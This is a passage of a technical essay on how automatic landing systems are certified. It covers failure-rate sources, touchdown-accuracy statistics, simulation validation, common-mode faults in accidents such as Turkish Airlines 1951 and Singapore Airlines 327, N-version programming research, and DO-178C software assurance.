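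Tye and Lloyd described the probability methods as generally quite simple, but it is hard to account for every failure. An elaborate system has so many possible failures that they thought a methodical search had the best chance of catching them all. According to PTC's *Explicit Modeling*, part of the manual for a fault-tree program, finding every combination of failures in a large system is very difficult, and analysts may omit some by accident. An omitted combination adds nothing to the total, so an incomplete tree understates the chance of losing the system.

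Each event in the tree also needs its own exposure time. PTC's *SAE Fault Tree Calculations*, from the same manual, lists factors that can determine this time, including the length of the flight, the phase in which the aircraft uses the part, the intervals between checks, and the percentage of failures that the monitors detect. With latent faults, the probability differs from one flight to the next. In the example with checks every 100 hours, the chance of one hidden and one fresh fault averages 1.4 in a million, but it is about twice that just before a check is due.

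Modern electronics have made it harder to analyze a system upward from its parts. The FAA accepts that nobody can trace every failure of every element in a microcircuit. Analysts may instead consider what each function does when it fails and make up for the lost detail with pessimistic assumptions, for instance that every failure of a unit has the effect they are worried about. They also tend to list only the most common ways a part can fail, and so can miss rarer ones. The FAA gives the example of an intermittent short circuit in the path of a monitored signal, which can prevent the monitor from detecting a fault. An analyst is more likely to think of this by starting from "the monitor misses a fault" and asking what could cause it than by starting with the part.

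### Where the failure rates come from

The best source for a part's failure rate is its record in similar service. The FAA wants applicants to use that record where it exists, and to use the steady rate after early manufacturing defects have shown up and before the part begins to wear out. New equipment may have no such record, and engineers have often used handbooks instead.

The most influential of these is the US military's MIL-HDBK-217. According to *Critique of MIL-HDBK-217* (Peter, Das and Pecht, 2015), the handbook's compilers fitted curves to field failure data to obtain a constant base rate for each type of part. The user multiplies this rate by factors for temperature, quality, environment and so on. The 1965 edition gave a single rate, 0.4 failures per million hours, for every single-chip integrated circuit. Later editions were more detailed but lagged behind the technology. When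 engineers extended the model for a 4K memory chip to a 64K chip, it predicted an average of 13 seconds between failures.

The handbook's last full revision came out in 1995, when the smallest features on a typical chip were more than 20 times larger than those on the commercial chips Peter and colleagues used for comparison. They argue that by the 1990s the reliability of electronics depended less on individual parts than on design, manufacturing and software interfaces, which a list of parts can't capture. They call continued use of the handbook misleading and don't think updating it would solve the problem.

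Industry has mostly updated it anyway. *A critique of reliability prediction techniques for avionics applications* lists several active successors, including the French FIDES method and the American 217Plus. The Aerospace Corporation's *Reliability Guidelines on Failure Rates for Space Electrical, Electromechanical, and Electronic Parts* (2025) still include published handbooks among their sources, along with vendor data.

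How well the predictions match service depends on the method and the equipment. The military handbook has tended to underestimate the reliability of electronics, which is the safer direction for an error. For an electronic gas turbine engine controller, a handbook from the telecommunications industry came closer to the failure rate in service. Charpenel, Cavernes and colleagues (1998), in *Comparison between field reliability and new prediction methodology on avionics embedded electronics*, reported very good agreement between a newer method's predictions and returns from the field. But they tested the method on only one kind of avionics equipment, so their result is weak evidence of how accurate it would be for other kinds.

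Service records also leave the failure rate uncertain. *Digital Systems Technical Analysis* (Hogle and Blythe, 1982) reports, using data from American airlines and avionics makers, that digital units could generally run for more than 2,000 hours between removals from the aircraft. Only about half of the removed units had a confirmed failure, which implies roughly 4,000 hours between confirmed failures. A channel of four such units would have a confirmed failure about once in 1,000 hours, the rate assumed here. Counting every removal would double that rate. The right figure probably lies between the two, because some of the units that worked on the test bench may have had intermittent faults that appeared only in flight.

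The FAA acknowledges that component failure rates usually aren't precise enough for accurate estimates, and asks applicants to compensate by being conservative. This is easy to do for two independent faults. If every rate in the triplex example were three times too low, the chance of losing the system to two such faults would be nine times higher, but still only about 1/160 of the limit for a loss with a warning. But if 3% of faults were shared instead of 1%, the chance of losing the system would exceed that limit.

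## Showing that a healthy system lands in the right place

All the channels of an autopilot can be working and agreeing closely while the aircraft floats too far down the runway in a tailwind. They calculate their commands in the same way, so a gust or a bend in the radio beam affects them all alike. Redundancy doesn't correct these errors, so designers have to show separately that the system lands accurately when nothing has failed.

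### One landing in a million

The FAA sets these limits for a system with no faults:

| Event | Permitted chance per landing |
|---|---|
| Touchdown less than 200 ft past the threshold | 1 in a million |
| Touchdown more than 2,700 ft past the threshold | 1 in a million |
| Outboard wheels more than 70 ft from the centreline of a 150 ft runway | 1 in a million |
| Touchdown hard enough to reach the structural limit load | 1 in a million |
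| Hazardous bank angle, such as one that puts a wingtip or engine on the ground | 1 in 10 million |

The limit for a healthy system is 2,700 ft. The 3,000 ft limit given earlier applies when analysing landings with a fault. The applicant can't improve these figures by counting landings that pilots make by hand.

If touchdown points follow a normal distribution, a chance of one in a million corresponds to 4.75 standard deviations from the average. The permitted zone is 2,500 ft long, so even a system that touches down in the middle of it on average can have a standard deviation of no more than:

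1,250 ÷ 4.75 ≈ 263 ft

At 130 knots an aircraft covers 263 ft in 1.2 seconds, so the duration of the flare can't vary by much more than a second. An aircraft whose outer wheels are 20 ft from its own centreline has 50 ft to spare on each side, so the standard deviation of its lateral touchdown position has to stay within about 10 ft.

Greater scatter in the touchdown point also increases the runway length required. Under EASA's *CS AWO.A.ALS.106 Performance demonstration* (2022) and the specifications that follow it, the landing distance can include the average touchdown point plus three standard deviations, all multiplied by 1.15. Halving a standard deviation of 263 ft would shorten the required runway by about 450 ft.

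An average over all conditions can hide poor performance in one of them. Suppose one landing in 100 has the aircraft's centre of gravity at its forward limit, and all the short landings come from that group. The average limit of one short landing in a million would then allow one in 10,000 within the group. EASA therefore adds a second test, in which one variable stays at its worst value while the others vary normally. This test generally permits ten times the average probability, or one in 100,000 for a short landing, so this aircraft could fail it. Wind has its own rule, which accounts for how often strong winds occur. The same looser figures can serve as the standard for a particular runway, where the slope and the beam are known.

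### What a hundred landings can show

Directly demonstrating a failure rate of one in a million would take about three million landings, all within the limits. Farnborough Air Sciences Trust's *Hawker Siddeley Trident 3 G-AWZI* lists a total of 19,482 landings for one airliner that flew from 1971 to 1985, and three million is about 154 times that number. A hundred successful test landings are still consistent with a true failure rate of three in 100.

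Engineers can learn more from the same hundred landings by measuring each touchdown point and fitting a curve to the results. But a standard deviation estimated from 100 landings is uncertain by about 7%, which matters as much here as it did for the comparator's threshold. If the true value is 10% larger than the estimate, a system that seems to land short once in a million landings actually does so nearly eight times in a million.

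The shape of the curve matters even more. Suppose that in one landing out of 100 the air is rough enough to double the scatter. The short limit is then only 2.38 standard deviations away on those landings, and the chance of a short landing rises to about:

0.01 × 0.0087 ≈ 9 × 10⁻⁵

That is nearly 90 times the limit. A programme of 100 test landings has more than a one-in-three chance of never encountering those conditions.

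### Simulating the rare landings

Applicants therefore usually rely on fast-time simulation, which runs without a pilot and much faster than real time. For each landing, the computer draws a weight, a centre of gravity, an approach speed, a wind, some turbulence and a beam error from distributions that represent the conditions the aircraft will meet in service. It then calculates the flight down to the runway and records the touchdown. With enough runs of this Monte Carlo method, engineers can simply count the landings outside the limits.

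The simulation can produce rare landings because many of them result from combinations of fairly ordinary conditions. A strong tailwind, a light aircraft and a high beam might each occur on one landing in 100. If they are independent, all three coincide once in a million landings, but engineers can measure each one separately with a modest amount of data.

This works less well when one condition dominates and its own extremes are poorly known. One wind model the FAA accepts uses about 2,000 records from British airlines' landings around the world. About 20 of them exceed the one-in-100 wind, enough to estimate it reasonably well. There are too few records to estimate the one-in-100,000 wind directly, so any figure for it has to be extrapolated. A wind limit in the flight manual removes some of this difficulty, provided crews observe it.

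The choice of wind model can matter more than the number of runs. For the same wind near the ground, vertical turbulence is about 70% stronger in the first of the FAA's models than in another. The FAA considers the gentler model more representative for testing head-up displays and also allows it for other landing systems. As an extreme case, suppose that all of a system's scatter comes from turbulence and grows in proportion to it. If the system just meets the one-in-a-million limit in the gentler model, it misses the touchdown limit about once in 400 landings in the rougher one. Real systems have other sources of scatter, so the difference should be smaller, but running the simulation ten times longer would not reduce it.

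### Fewer runs for the same answer

If one landing in a million is bad, a million runs of an accurate simulation would produce only one bad landing on average. To estimate that rate with a standard error of 35%, engineers would need about eight bad landings, and therefore about eight million runs.

Subset simulation gets there with far fewer. Mumm, Löbl and Holzapfel (2016), in *Failure Probability Analysis of an Automatic Landing System*, applied it to a landing system for light aircraft developed at the Technical University of Munich. To find the bank angle exceeded once in a million landings, the method starts with 500 random landings and picks out the 50 with the steepest bank. It then makes small random changes to the wind, turbulence and other inputs of those 50. It accepts changes according to how likely the new inputs are, and rejects any that bring the bank angle back below the level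 of the first 50. This continues until there are 500 landings, all of which belong to the worst tenth. The steepest tenth of the new group represents the worst hundredth of all landings, and the procedure starts again from there. Six levels give:

(1/10)⁶ = 10⁻⁶

That takes about 3,000 runs instead of eight million, for the same standard error of 35%.

In the Munich simulation, the bank angle exceeded 3.6° once in a million landings, and the angle between the nose and the runway exceeded 2.5° equally rarely. Both are well within the 5° limit set for each. But Mumm and colleagues cut off the average wind at 5 knots, and on the distribution they list, about 70% of crosswinds would be stronger than that. They say that higher winds, more sensor errors and uncertainties in the aerodynamics remain to be analysed. The result is therefore good evidence for the method, but little evidence of how the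 aircraft would land on a windy day.

The method can also miss failures that give no warning, such as a switch between control modes at one particular height and speed, because it searches for bad landings by starting from slightly bad ones.

### When a simulation counts as validated

A simulation is validated when it reproduces real landings closely enough for engineers to trust it for landings nobody has flown. According to EASA, applicants have typically used programmes of 100 landings to show this. Instruments on the test aircraft record its path, sink rate, touchdown point and beam deviations, as well as the wind. Engineers compare these recordings with simulated landings, moment by moment, through the approach, flare and touchdown. They can also check whether the simulated touchdown points scatter in the same pattern as the real ones.

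The flight tests should reach the steady wind limits used in the simulation, typically at least 25 knots of headwind, 15 of crosswind and 10 of tailwind. Because those winds may not occur during testing, the FAA accepts as few as four landings at 80% of the limit or more, provided the applicant has tried to reach the full value. For a 15-knot crosswind, that means four landings at 12 knots or above. EASA allows the same, but only if the simulation matches those landings, the aircraft's loading was close to the worst case, and the recordings show that the autopilot had control to spare. The simulation must also show some remaining margin at the full wind.

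The rules for high airports, where the air is thinner and aircraft land faster, limit how far an applicant can use simulation to go beyond the elevation tested. An applicant who tests at an airport 1,000 ft above sea level can use simulation to claim 6,000 ft. Tests at 5,000 ft support a claim of 8,000 ft, and tests at 9,000 ft support only 10,000 ft. At 11,000 ft and above, simulation cannot extend the claim beyond the test elevation.

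In these high-altitude tests, if a landing misses the touchdown limits and the data show that abnormal circumstances unrelated to the system were responsible, the applicant must repeat it successfully. That is fair if, for example, a vehicle disturbed the radio beam. But rare bad landings nearly always involve something abnormal, so if testers excuse them one at a time, they will underestimate how often such landings happen.

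Simulations with a human pilot have to run in real time, so systems that guide a manual landing through a head-up display get much less simulation. The FAA typically expects at least 1,000 simulated landings and 100 real ones for a new system, flown by pilots of varied experience. Even if all 1,000 simulated landings were within the limits, they would rule out only failure rates above about three in 1,000. EASA allows an alternative that concentrates on the hardest conditions, with 80 simulator approaches at the wind limits and go-arounds on no more than 20%.

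### The Trident's recorded landings

The Trident's approval relied heavily on actual landings. According to *Trident Autoland*, one test aircraft had made about 1,500 automatic flares by November 1966. *The Advance Towards Category Three Automatic Landings* (1971) reports that a large number of landings by the manufacturer's test Tridents persuaded the Air Registration Board to approve automatic landing in Category II weather. BEA then used flight data recorders in its Tridents to gather evidence for Category III.

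An airline fleet could make more landings than a few test aircraft, on more runways and with ordinary crews. In Category II the captain could see the runway in time to take over, so the passengers were not relying on an unproven capability. By 1975, according to 50SKYSHADES's *Why there was more to the HS Trident*, the permitted minimums were a decision height of 12 ft and a visual range of 75 m.

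It is harder to establish how many landings BEA recorded, but the number must have been far short of three million. The recordings would have been useful mainly for measuring how much touchdown point and sink rate varied, and for showing whether landings in service resembled those in the tests.

The Trident may also have landed too hard. Airways' *Worlds first automatic landing* says that inaccurate automatic flares caused rather hard landings, which fatigued the wing spars of many aircraft, and that airlines retired the affected Tridents instead of paying for repairs. This is plausible, but the account is a brief one from the trade press, and gusts and repeated flights also fatigue wing spars. If the account is right, the one-in-a-million limit for hard landings doesn't cover the inaccuracy that caused the damage. That limit concerns single landings at the structural limit, so a system could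 meet it while making thousands of landings that were each a little too firm.

### 725 landings in airline service

Airlines seldom publish their automatic landing records. In *Automatic Landings in Daily Operation*, a July 2011 article in Airbus's safety magazine, Norden reports that a European airline recorded 725 automatic landings over three years and counted five as unsuccessful. None of the five had significant consequences. In one example, the system dropped from fail-operational to fail-passive at 500 ft.

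An unsuccessful landing in such a count may therefore have ended safely in the right place. On the form *Operational demonstration form Auto Approach and Auto Land Performance* (2016), from Kosovo's civil aviation authority (AACK), a landing counts as successful only if no relevant system fails, the aircraft flares and lines up properly, and it touches down 60 to 900 m past the threshold without excessive sink or bank. The airline in Norden's example may have used slightly different criteria.

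Five in 725 is 0.7%, and the true rate could plausibly be between 0.2% and 1.6%. That is well below the 5% the FAA tolerates in flight tests. But even if none of the 725 landings missed the touchdown limits, the true rate of misses could still be as high as one in 240, about 4,000 times the permitted one in a million. The sample shows that automatic landing is dependable enough for routine use, and it would probably have exposed a badly wrong simulation. It can't confirm the one-in-a-million claim, and it comes from a single unnamed airline that the manufacturer chose.

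Norden's three accounts of landings that went wrong are more informative than the success rate. At New York's Kennedy airport, an A340-500 landed automatically in good visibility with a crosswind of about 22 knots, against a limit of 23. It was 10 knots too fast at 50 ft, and a departing jet had probably disturbed the localizer beam. After touchdown the aircraft veered left and hit two runway edge lights before the crew regained control. At Singapore, the localizer signal was wrong by up to 137 microamperes for about ten seconds, more than five times the tracking error the FAA normally allows below 300 ft. A warning came on and the pilots landed by hand. At Taipei, another beam disturbance pulled the aircraft off the centerline during the rollout, and the crew took over.

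A disturbed beam contributed to all three. In fog, airports keep aircraft and vehicles out of the areas where they would distort the signal, but in clear weather they usually don't. A simulation that assumes a protected beam therefore doesn't apply to many of the automatic landings that crews make. The Kennedy landing also combined a wind and a speed that were each near the limit of what the tests cover, much like the simulated bad landings.

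Conditions can also change after approval. Some Airbus aircraft carried navigation units with outdated tables of magnetic variation, the slowly shifting difference between magnetic and true north. Where the table was wrong by more than two or three degrees, the aircraft steered noticeably worse during the landing and rollout, although no equipment had broken. Airbus responded by publishing a yearly list of airports where aircraft with those units could no longer land automatically.

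## Faults that reach every channel

In Norden's examples, disturbed beams and outdated magnetic tables caused errors in every channel of the landing system at once, so voting couldn't correct them. Such shared faults made up most of the risk calculated earlier. They can arise because channels depend on the same measurement or contain the same design mistake.

### One altimeter and the throttles

On 25 February 2009, Turkish Airlines flight 1951, a Boeing 737-800, crashed in a field 1.5 km short of the runway at Amsterdam's Schiphol airport, killing nine of the 135 people on board. The crew was flying a Category I approach on one autopilot, not an automatic landing, but the throttles had closed as they would just before touchdown. The Dutch Safety Board's *Crashed during approach, Boeing 737-800, near Amsterdam Schiphol Airport, 25 February 2009* (2010) traces the throttle closure to the left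 radio altimeter, one of two on the aircraft, which gave a height of −8 ft when the aircraft was at 2,000 ft.

Each autopilot had its own altimeter, and the right-hand autopilot, which was flying, received the correct height. The autothrottle used the left-hand altimeter and would switch to the right-hand one only if the left-hand one signalled a fault. The left-hand altimeter's −8 ft reading was marked as valid, so the autothrottle kept using it. The Board never found the cause of the reading.

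At the end of a normal landing, the autothrottle closes the throttles and holds them closed when the height is below 27 ft, the flaps are far enough down, and the autopilot is no longer holding a constant altitude. Air traffic control had turned the aircraft onto the localizer only 5.5 nautical miles from the runway, about 170 ft above the glideslope, so the crew had to descend and slow down at the same time. Selecting a descent met the last of the three conditions, and the throttles closed, as the crew expected.

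The cockpit display showed the word RETARD. In *Report of the Flight Crew Human Factors Investigation*, written for the Board, Dekker (2009) points out that the same word also appears in an ordinary descent mode, where the autothrottle still protects the aircraft from flying too slowly, unlike in the landing mode.

As the speed fell, the autopilot kept raising the nose to stay on the glideslope. The aircraft slowed through its selected speed of 144 knots at 750 ft, while the crew was doing the landing checklist. At 460 ft, 24 seconds later, the control columns began to shake, warning of a stall. The first officer pushed the throttles forward. The captain then took over the controls, and the autothrottle, which was still engaged, pulled the throttles back. By the time the crew selected full power, nine seconds after the warning began, the aircraft had stalled about 350 ft above the ground.

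Comparing the −8 ft reading with the other altimeter's would have exposed the fault at once. The autothrottle did not make that comparison, and Dekker says the same was true of all 737s of this generation built before 2005. But when the crew armed the speed brakes, panels on the wings that open after touchdown, the disagreement between the altimeters triggered an amber light warning them not to. The crew moved the lever in and out several times without discussing the light.

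He thinks the crew may have chosen the right autopilot partly to keep the left altimeter's fault from affecting the automatic systems. They could not have learned from their manuals or training that the autothrottle still depended on the left altimeter. EASA has a stricter rule for fail-operational landing systems, which must also have a fail-operational autothrottle unless losing automatic speed control would have only a minor effect.

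Boeing already knew the throttles could close in this way. In 2004 its safety review board considered two incidents, at 2,100 ft and 1,200 ft. After statistical analysis and simulator tests, Boeing concluded that pilots had enough warnings to notice and recover. The pilots had the same job as in a fail-passive landing, but without the immediate fault warning that a fail-passive system must give.

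The statistics were also incomplete. Flight data showed several times as many false altimeter readings as pilots had reported. Two crews had similar incidents shortly before the accident but didn't report them, because they couldn't reproduce the fault on the ground. The Dutch Safety Board (2010) suggested that Boeing might have reanalysed the problem sooner if it had received more reports.

A week after the accident, Boeing sent a notice about it to every airline flying the 737. The Board recommended more reliable altimeters, an improved autothrottle, an audible low-speed warning if tests showed that it worked, and regular training in recovering from a stall on approach. Dekker criticised Boeing's advice to pilots, which amounted to watching the automatic systems more closely and intervening earlier. The advice left the aircraft exposed to the same single failure, and people are poor at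 noticing when something fails to happen, such as a falling speed levelling off.

### Three receivers and one beam

Singapore Airlines flight 327, a Boeing 777 from Manchester, landed at Munich on 3 November 2011 with three autopilot computers and three localizer receivers, all working. The visibility was 2 km and the cloud base 300 ft, and the captain chose an automatic landing. Just ahead, a BAe 146-RJ85 regional jet was taking off from the same runway. As the jet climbed away, it passed in front of the localizer antenna beyond the far end of the runway and distorted the beam.

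According to Germany's accident investigation bureau, the BFU, all three receivers picked up identical signals, so nothing on board indicated a fault. The disturbance was also too short for monitors on the ground to register. The autopilot followed the beam to the left.

The signal became irregular when the 777 was at about 110 ft. The aircraft banked 3.5° and touched down on its left main wheels first. The captain pressed the go-around buttons at almost the same moment, but the first wheel contact had already disabled the automatic go-around. Both pilots then pushed the right rudder pedal, which had no effect at first because the autopilot was still steering left. The aircraft ran off the runway at 123 knots. When the pilots' pressure on the pedals disconnected the autopilot, the aircraft swung about 40° to the right, crossed the runway and stopped on the grass on the other side. None of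 the 162 people on board was injured.

The landing would probably have gone normally in thick fog. Under international guidance for such weather, a departing aircraft should pass over the localizer antenna before the next arrival descends below 200 ft. At Munich, the RJ85 passed over the antenna 13 seconds after the 777 had touched down. Controllers were using normal spacing because the weather had improved, and the crew hadn't told them about the automatic landing. The air traffic service said the controller would have held the RJ85 back if he had known.

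Two other circumstances made the disturbance worse. The airport had moved the antenna from 350 m to 1,000 m beyond the runway, to reduce reflections from the Airbus A380, so departing aircraft took longer to clear it. The RJ85 had also started its take-off partway along the runway and climbed slowly, which left it unusually low in front of the antenna.

The airline's manual recommended automatic landing when visibility was 2 km or less, or when the cloud base was at or below 500 ft. It also warned pilots to guard the controls, because aircraft and vehicles could disturb the beam in those same conditions. The BFU listed the recommendation among the causes. The airline later added guidance on going around after touchdown and introduced simulator training for late beam deviations. The BFU also wanted crews everywhere to tell air traffic control when they planned an automatic landing outside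 low-visibility procedures.

A similar incident had occurred at Manchester seven years earlier. *Boeing 757-3CQ, G-JMAA, 23 November 2004*, a British investigation report, describes how a departing Embraer 145 disturbed the localizer and the landing 757 rolled unexpectedly during the flare. The commander disconnected the autopilots and landed safely. Controllers had cancelled low-visibility procedures shortly beforehand, but the crew had not received the news.

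The same kind of interference can affect the glideslope signal. *767 freighter descended below glideslope after signal interference from taxiing aircraft*, a report by Australia's transport accident investigator, the ATSB, attributes the descent to A380s taxiing near the transmitter. The autopilot notified the crew that it was operating in a degraded mode, but the pilot continued the approach. The ATSB reports that Boeing plans to release 767 software in 2027 that addresses this kind of error.

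### When every channel disconnects at once

Making the monitors more sensitive to beam disturbances doesn't fully solve the problem, because three healthy channels with identical monitors would all detect the same disturbance and might all disconnect at 80 ft, leaving the pilots with no automatic control. This is one reason for EASA's rule against redundant parts disengaging together. A designer has to prevent the channels from all following a bad signal and from all shutting down because of it.

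One solution is to stop using the beam for a few seconds without disconnecting. The 777 has a monitor that can detect interference, ignore the beam, and hold the aircraft's attitude using its inertial sensors, which measure acceleration and rotation and need no outside signal. If the aircraft is drifting sideways at 1 ft a second, ten seconds without correction moves it 10 ft off the centreline, which is tolerable. Thirty seconds would move it 30 ft, and a gust could push it further. The 777 at Munich had this monitor but still followed the disturbed signal.

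A fixed limit can also catch some shared errors. In the Singapore landing that Norden describes, both receivers gave similar false readings, so comparing them would have shown little. The warning came on because the deviation exceeded a limit set for the last part of the approach. Such a limit catches only large errors, and it can't distinguish a bent beam from an aircraft that has drifted off course.

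EASA also requires that the aircraft still be able to abandon the landing with an automatic go-around if the ground transmitter shuts down completely and the channels lose their shared signal.

### Altimeters and 5G

Transmitters on the ground can cause the same fault in more than one radio altimeter. The altimeters operate between 4.2 and 4.4 GHz and must detect a faint echo. In January 2022, American phone companies started 5G service in a band that now reaches from 3.7 to 3.98 GHz. Regulators had left a gap of 220 MHz, but many older altimeters had filters that let in strong signals from well outside the altimeter band. Two altimeters of the same model on one aircraft pass a mast at the same time, so both can lose the echo or give a false height.

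A plausible wrong height is more dangerous than a lost echo, because the altimeter can signal a fault when it loses the echo. If every altimeter reads 30 ft too high, all the channels will agree, and a flare meant to begin at 50 ft will begin at a true height of 20 ft.

In December 2021 the FAA banned automatic landings, and other operations that depend on radio altimeters, at airports where it expected 5G interference. It then approved individual altimeter models as manufacturers showed that the models could tolerate the interference. Phone companies limited their transmissions near airports, and airlines fitted filters or new altimeters. Since February 2024, airliners flying in the 48 contiguous states have needed altimeters that meet a minimum standard for interference tolerance. Investigators have not attributed any accident to 5G interference.

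The gap may soon shrink, because a law passed in July 2025 requires the Federal Communications Commission, which manages American radio spectrum, to auction at least another 100 MHz between 3.98 and 4.2 GHz within two years. In January 2026 the FAA proposed that aircraft carry a new generation of more tolerant altimeters, with deadlines starting around the end of the decade. Airlines would have to replace some equipment they recently upgraded.

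### Identical programs

A design mistake can affect every channel without an outside disturbance. If three computers run the same program on the same input, they make the same mistake at the same moment, so the vote shows no disagreement.

The best-known example is the first Ariane 5 rocket, which had two inertial reference units running identical software carried over from the slower Ariane 4. About 37 seconds into the launch sequence in June 1996, the rocket's horizontal velocity produced a number too large for the software to convert, and the active unit shut down. The backup had already shut down 72 milliseconds earlier for the same reason. The rocket veered off course and broke up. Having two units would have protected it well against a broken component, but neither unit had one, and both failed because of the software they shared.

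Engineers can instead commission several programs from separate teams, run a different one in each channel and compare the results. This method, called N-version programming, depends on the assumption that teams working separately will make different mistakes.

Knight and Leveson (1986) tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 programs from one specification. Each program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. After each had passed 200 random acceptance tests, Knight and Leveson ran all 27 on a million random cases and checked the answers against those of another, heavily tested program.

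The programs were fairly good. Six never failed, and the worst failed on fewer than one case in 100. But they often failed together:

| Programs wrong on the same case | Number of cases |
|---|---|
| 2 | 551 |
| 3 | 343 |
| 4 | 242 |
| 5 | 73 |
| 6 | 32 |
| 7 | 12 |
| 8 | 2 |

At least two programs failed together on 1,255 cases. If the programs had failed independently, their individual failure rates would have produced about 127 such cases. Three or more failed together on 704 of those 1,255 cases, when fewer than one would be expected if failures were independent.

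By the same counts, an average program failed on about 700 cases in a million. At least two programs in a group of three failed on about 37 cases in a million, averaged over every possible group. Voting would therefore have reduced failures by a factor of 19, which is a useful improvement, but the factor would have been more than 600 if the programs had failed independently.

Some programmers had made the same mistake, such as comparing the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which lost precision. Others had made different mistakes that happened to affect the same unusual arrangements of points. Eckhardt and Lee (1985) had already explained, in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Multiversion Software Subject to Coincident Errors*, that separate teams should be expected to fail together because some inputs are harder than others for everybody.

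Suppose that one input in 1,000 is difficult, that each programmer has a one in ten chance of getting it wrong, and that everyone handles the rest correctly. Each program then fails on one input in 10,000. Independence predicts that two programs will fail together on one in 100 million, but the actual rate is:

1/1,000 × 1/10 × 1/10 = 1/100,000

That is 1,000 times higher, even though the programmers never communicated.

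### Objections to the experiment

Supporters of N-version programming, above all Algirdas Avizienis's group at the University of California, Los Angeles, objected that the programmers were students, that 200 acceptance tests were too few, and that the experiment had not followed a strict method for keeping teams apart and resolving ambiguities. They argued that a better process would lead to fewer shared mistakes. *In Search of Effective Diversity* (Avizienis, Lyu and Schütz, 1988) described a project with Honeywell in which six teams each wrote an automatic landing program in a different programming language. It reported very few faults that appeared in more than one version.

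Knight and Leveson answered their critics in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight and Leveson Experiment* (1990). They had tested only whether separately written programs fail independently, and found that these programs did not. They had never concluded that using several versions was useless. The Los Angeles group's earlier experiments had also used students.

The critics reasonably questioned the size of the effect. Professional teams with better specifications might well share fewer mistakes than these students, and one missile problem is little evidence of how many fewer. But anyone who multiplies failure rates needs positive evidence that the failures are independent. A small count of shared faults doesn't provide it, because a single shared fault in a rarely used part of the program can dominate the combined failure rate.

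Different versions also can't correct a mistake in the specification they share. In *N-Version Software Demonstration for Digital Flight Controls* (Mulcare and Barton, 1987), four programmers at Lockheed-Georgia wrote separate versions of a flight control program that included automatic landing. Their questions exposed incomplete and incorrect logic in the specification, which took a good deal of time to correct. Having four people read the specification closely helped find these errors, but any error that nobody questioned would have gone into all four versions, just as the corrections did.

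The voter was another common element. Mulcare and Barton acknowledged that a fault in it could defeat all four programs. They considered using several different voters but decided against it because of the added complexity.

### Aircraft that use different software anyway

Even imperfect diversity can catch some faults that identical programs would all contain, and Airbus has used it since the 1980s. *Airbus A320/A330/A340 Electrical Flight Controls* (Brière and Traverse, 1993) describes two types of computer on the A320, built by different manufacturers with different processors, that can each control the aircraft in pitch and roll. Each computer has one unit that issues commands and another that checks them. The two units run different programs, so there are four in all. If a mistake is confined to one type of computer, the other type keeps working.

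Boeing chose a narrower form of diversity for the 777. *Triple-Triple Redundant 777 Primary Flight Computer* (Yeh, 1996) describes three computers, each containing three processors of different makes. All nine processors run the same source program, which three different compilers translate into machine instructions. This protects against a defect in a processor or compiler but not against an error in the program itself. Boeing originally planned to use separately written programs. It reportedly dropped the plan because the teams asked so many questions about the requirements that the answers were making them less independent, and it put the effort into one program instead.

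That is a sensible argument when money and good engineers are limited. Three programs cost more to write, and every later change has to go into all three correctly. Their outputs also differ slightly when nothing is wrong, because they round numbers or filter signals differently, which makes the comparison threshold harder to set.

Regulators give some credit for diversity without quantifying it. ARP4754A, an industry standard for developing aircraft systems, normally requires the strictest development process for a function whose failure could be catastrophic. If the catastrophe could happen only when two sufficiently different and independent functions both fail, the developer may use the second-strictest process for both.

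### Three billion hours

A developer could try to avoid these arguments by testing the finished program long enough to measure its failure rate. Software doesn't wear out, but it still fails in service at a rate that depends on how often it meets an input it handles wrongly.

Two papers published in 1993 explain why testing can't establish the rates that regulators want. Butler and Finelli wrote *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, and Littlewood and Strigini wrote *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. The basic calculation is the earlier one for accident-free landings, applied to hours. To have 95% confidence that the failure rate λ is below one in a billion hours, the tester needs a failure-free run of *T* hours, so long that a program at exactly that rate would have had only a 5% chance of completing it:

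e^(−λ*T*) = 0.05

*T* = 3.0 ÷ 10⁻⁹ = 3 billion hours

This is about 342,000 years. With 10,000 copies running in parallel, the testing would still take 34 years, and the inputs would have to occur in the same proportions as in real flights. A fleet of 10,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would take a century to accumulate the same hours. If the software failed during that time, the developer would have to fix it and start again, because the fix might have introduced another fault.

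According to Littlewood and Strigini, if the only evidence about a program is that it has run for *T* hours without failing, it has roughly an even chance of running for another *T* hours without failing. A year of testing without a failure therefore supports a modest claim about the next year and almost no claim about the next 100,000 years.

Several versions seem to offer a shortcut. If each of three programs fails once in 100,000 hours, testing each for 300,000 hours could show it, which is feasible with a few dozen machines. Treating each hour as a separate trial, the chance that two fail in the same hour would be:

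3 × (10⁻⁵)² = 3 × 10⁻¹⁰

That would meet the limit of one in a billion only if the programs failed independently. If all three shared one failure in 1,000, the shared failures alone would occur once in 100 million hours, ten times the allowed rate. Measuring so small a rate of shared failures takes about as long as testing the whole system, as Butler and Finelli point out, so the assumption of independence is untestable too.

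### What regulators accept instead

Regulators therefore accept development assurance for software instead of a measured failure rate. Development assurance is evidence that the developer specified, wrote and checked the program with care proportionate to the harm it could do. The FAA and EASA both accept DO-178C (2011), published by the American standards body RTCA, as a way to provide that evidence.

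The safety analysis assigns the software a level according to the worst failure it could cause. Each level has a list of objectives, and the higher levels require a different person from the author to check more of the work:

| Level | Worst effect of an error | Objectives | How thoroughly tests must exercise the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | Each condition must affect its decision independently |
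| B | Hazardous | 69 | Each decision must come out both ways |
| C | Major | 62 | Each statement must run |
| D | Minor | 26 | No requirement |

(Software that can't affect safety is Level E and has no objectives.)

The developer must trace every requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it, and trace every piece of code back to a requirement. Engineers write the tests from the requirements, then measure how much of the code the tests exercised. If no test reached a piece of code, a test or requirement may be missing, or the code may not belong there.

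A simplified version of the autothrottle logic from the Amsterdam accident shows what the Level A test involves. Suppose the program closes the throttles when the autothrottle is on, the height is below 27 ft, the flaps are down and the autopilot isn't holding altitude. These four conditions have 16 combinations, but the test needs only five. In one, all four conditions are true and the throttles close. In each of the others, a different condition is false and the throttles stay open. A program that passes has the right logic, but it would still have closed the throttles at 2,000 ft over Amsterdam because the data it received met all four conditions.

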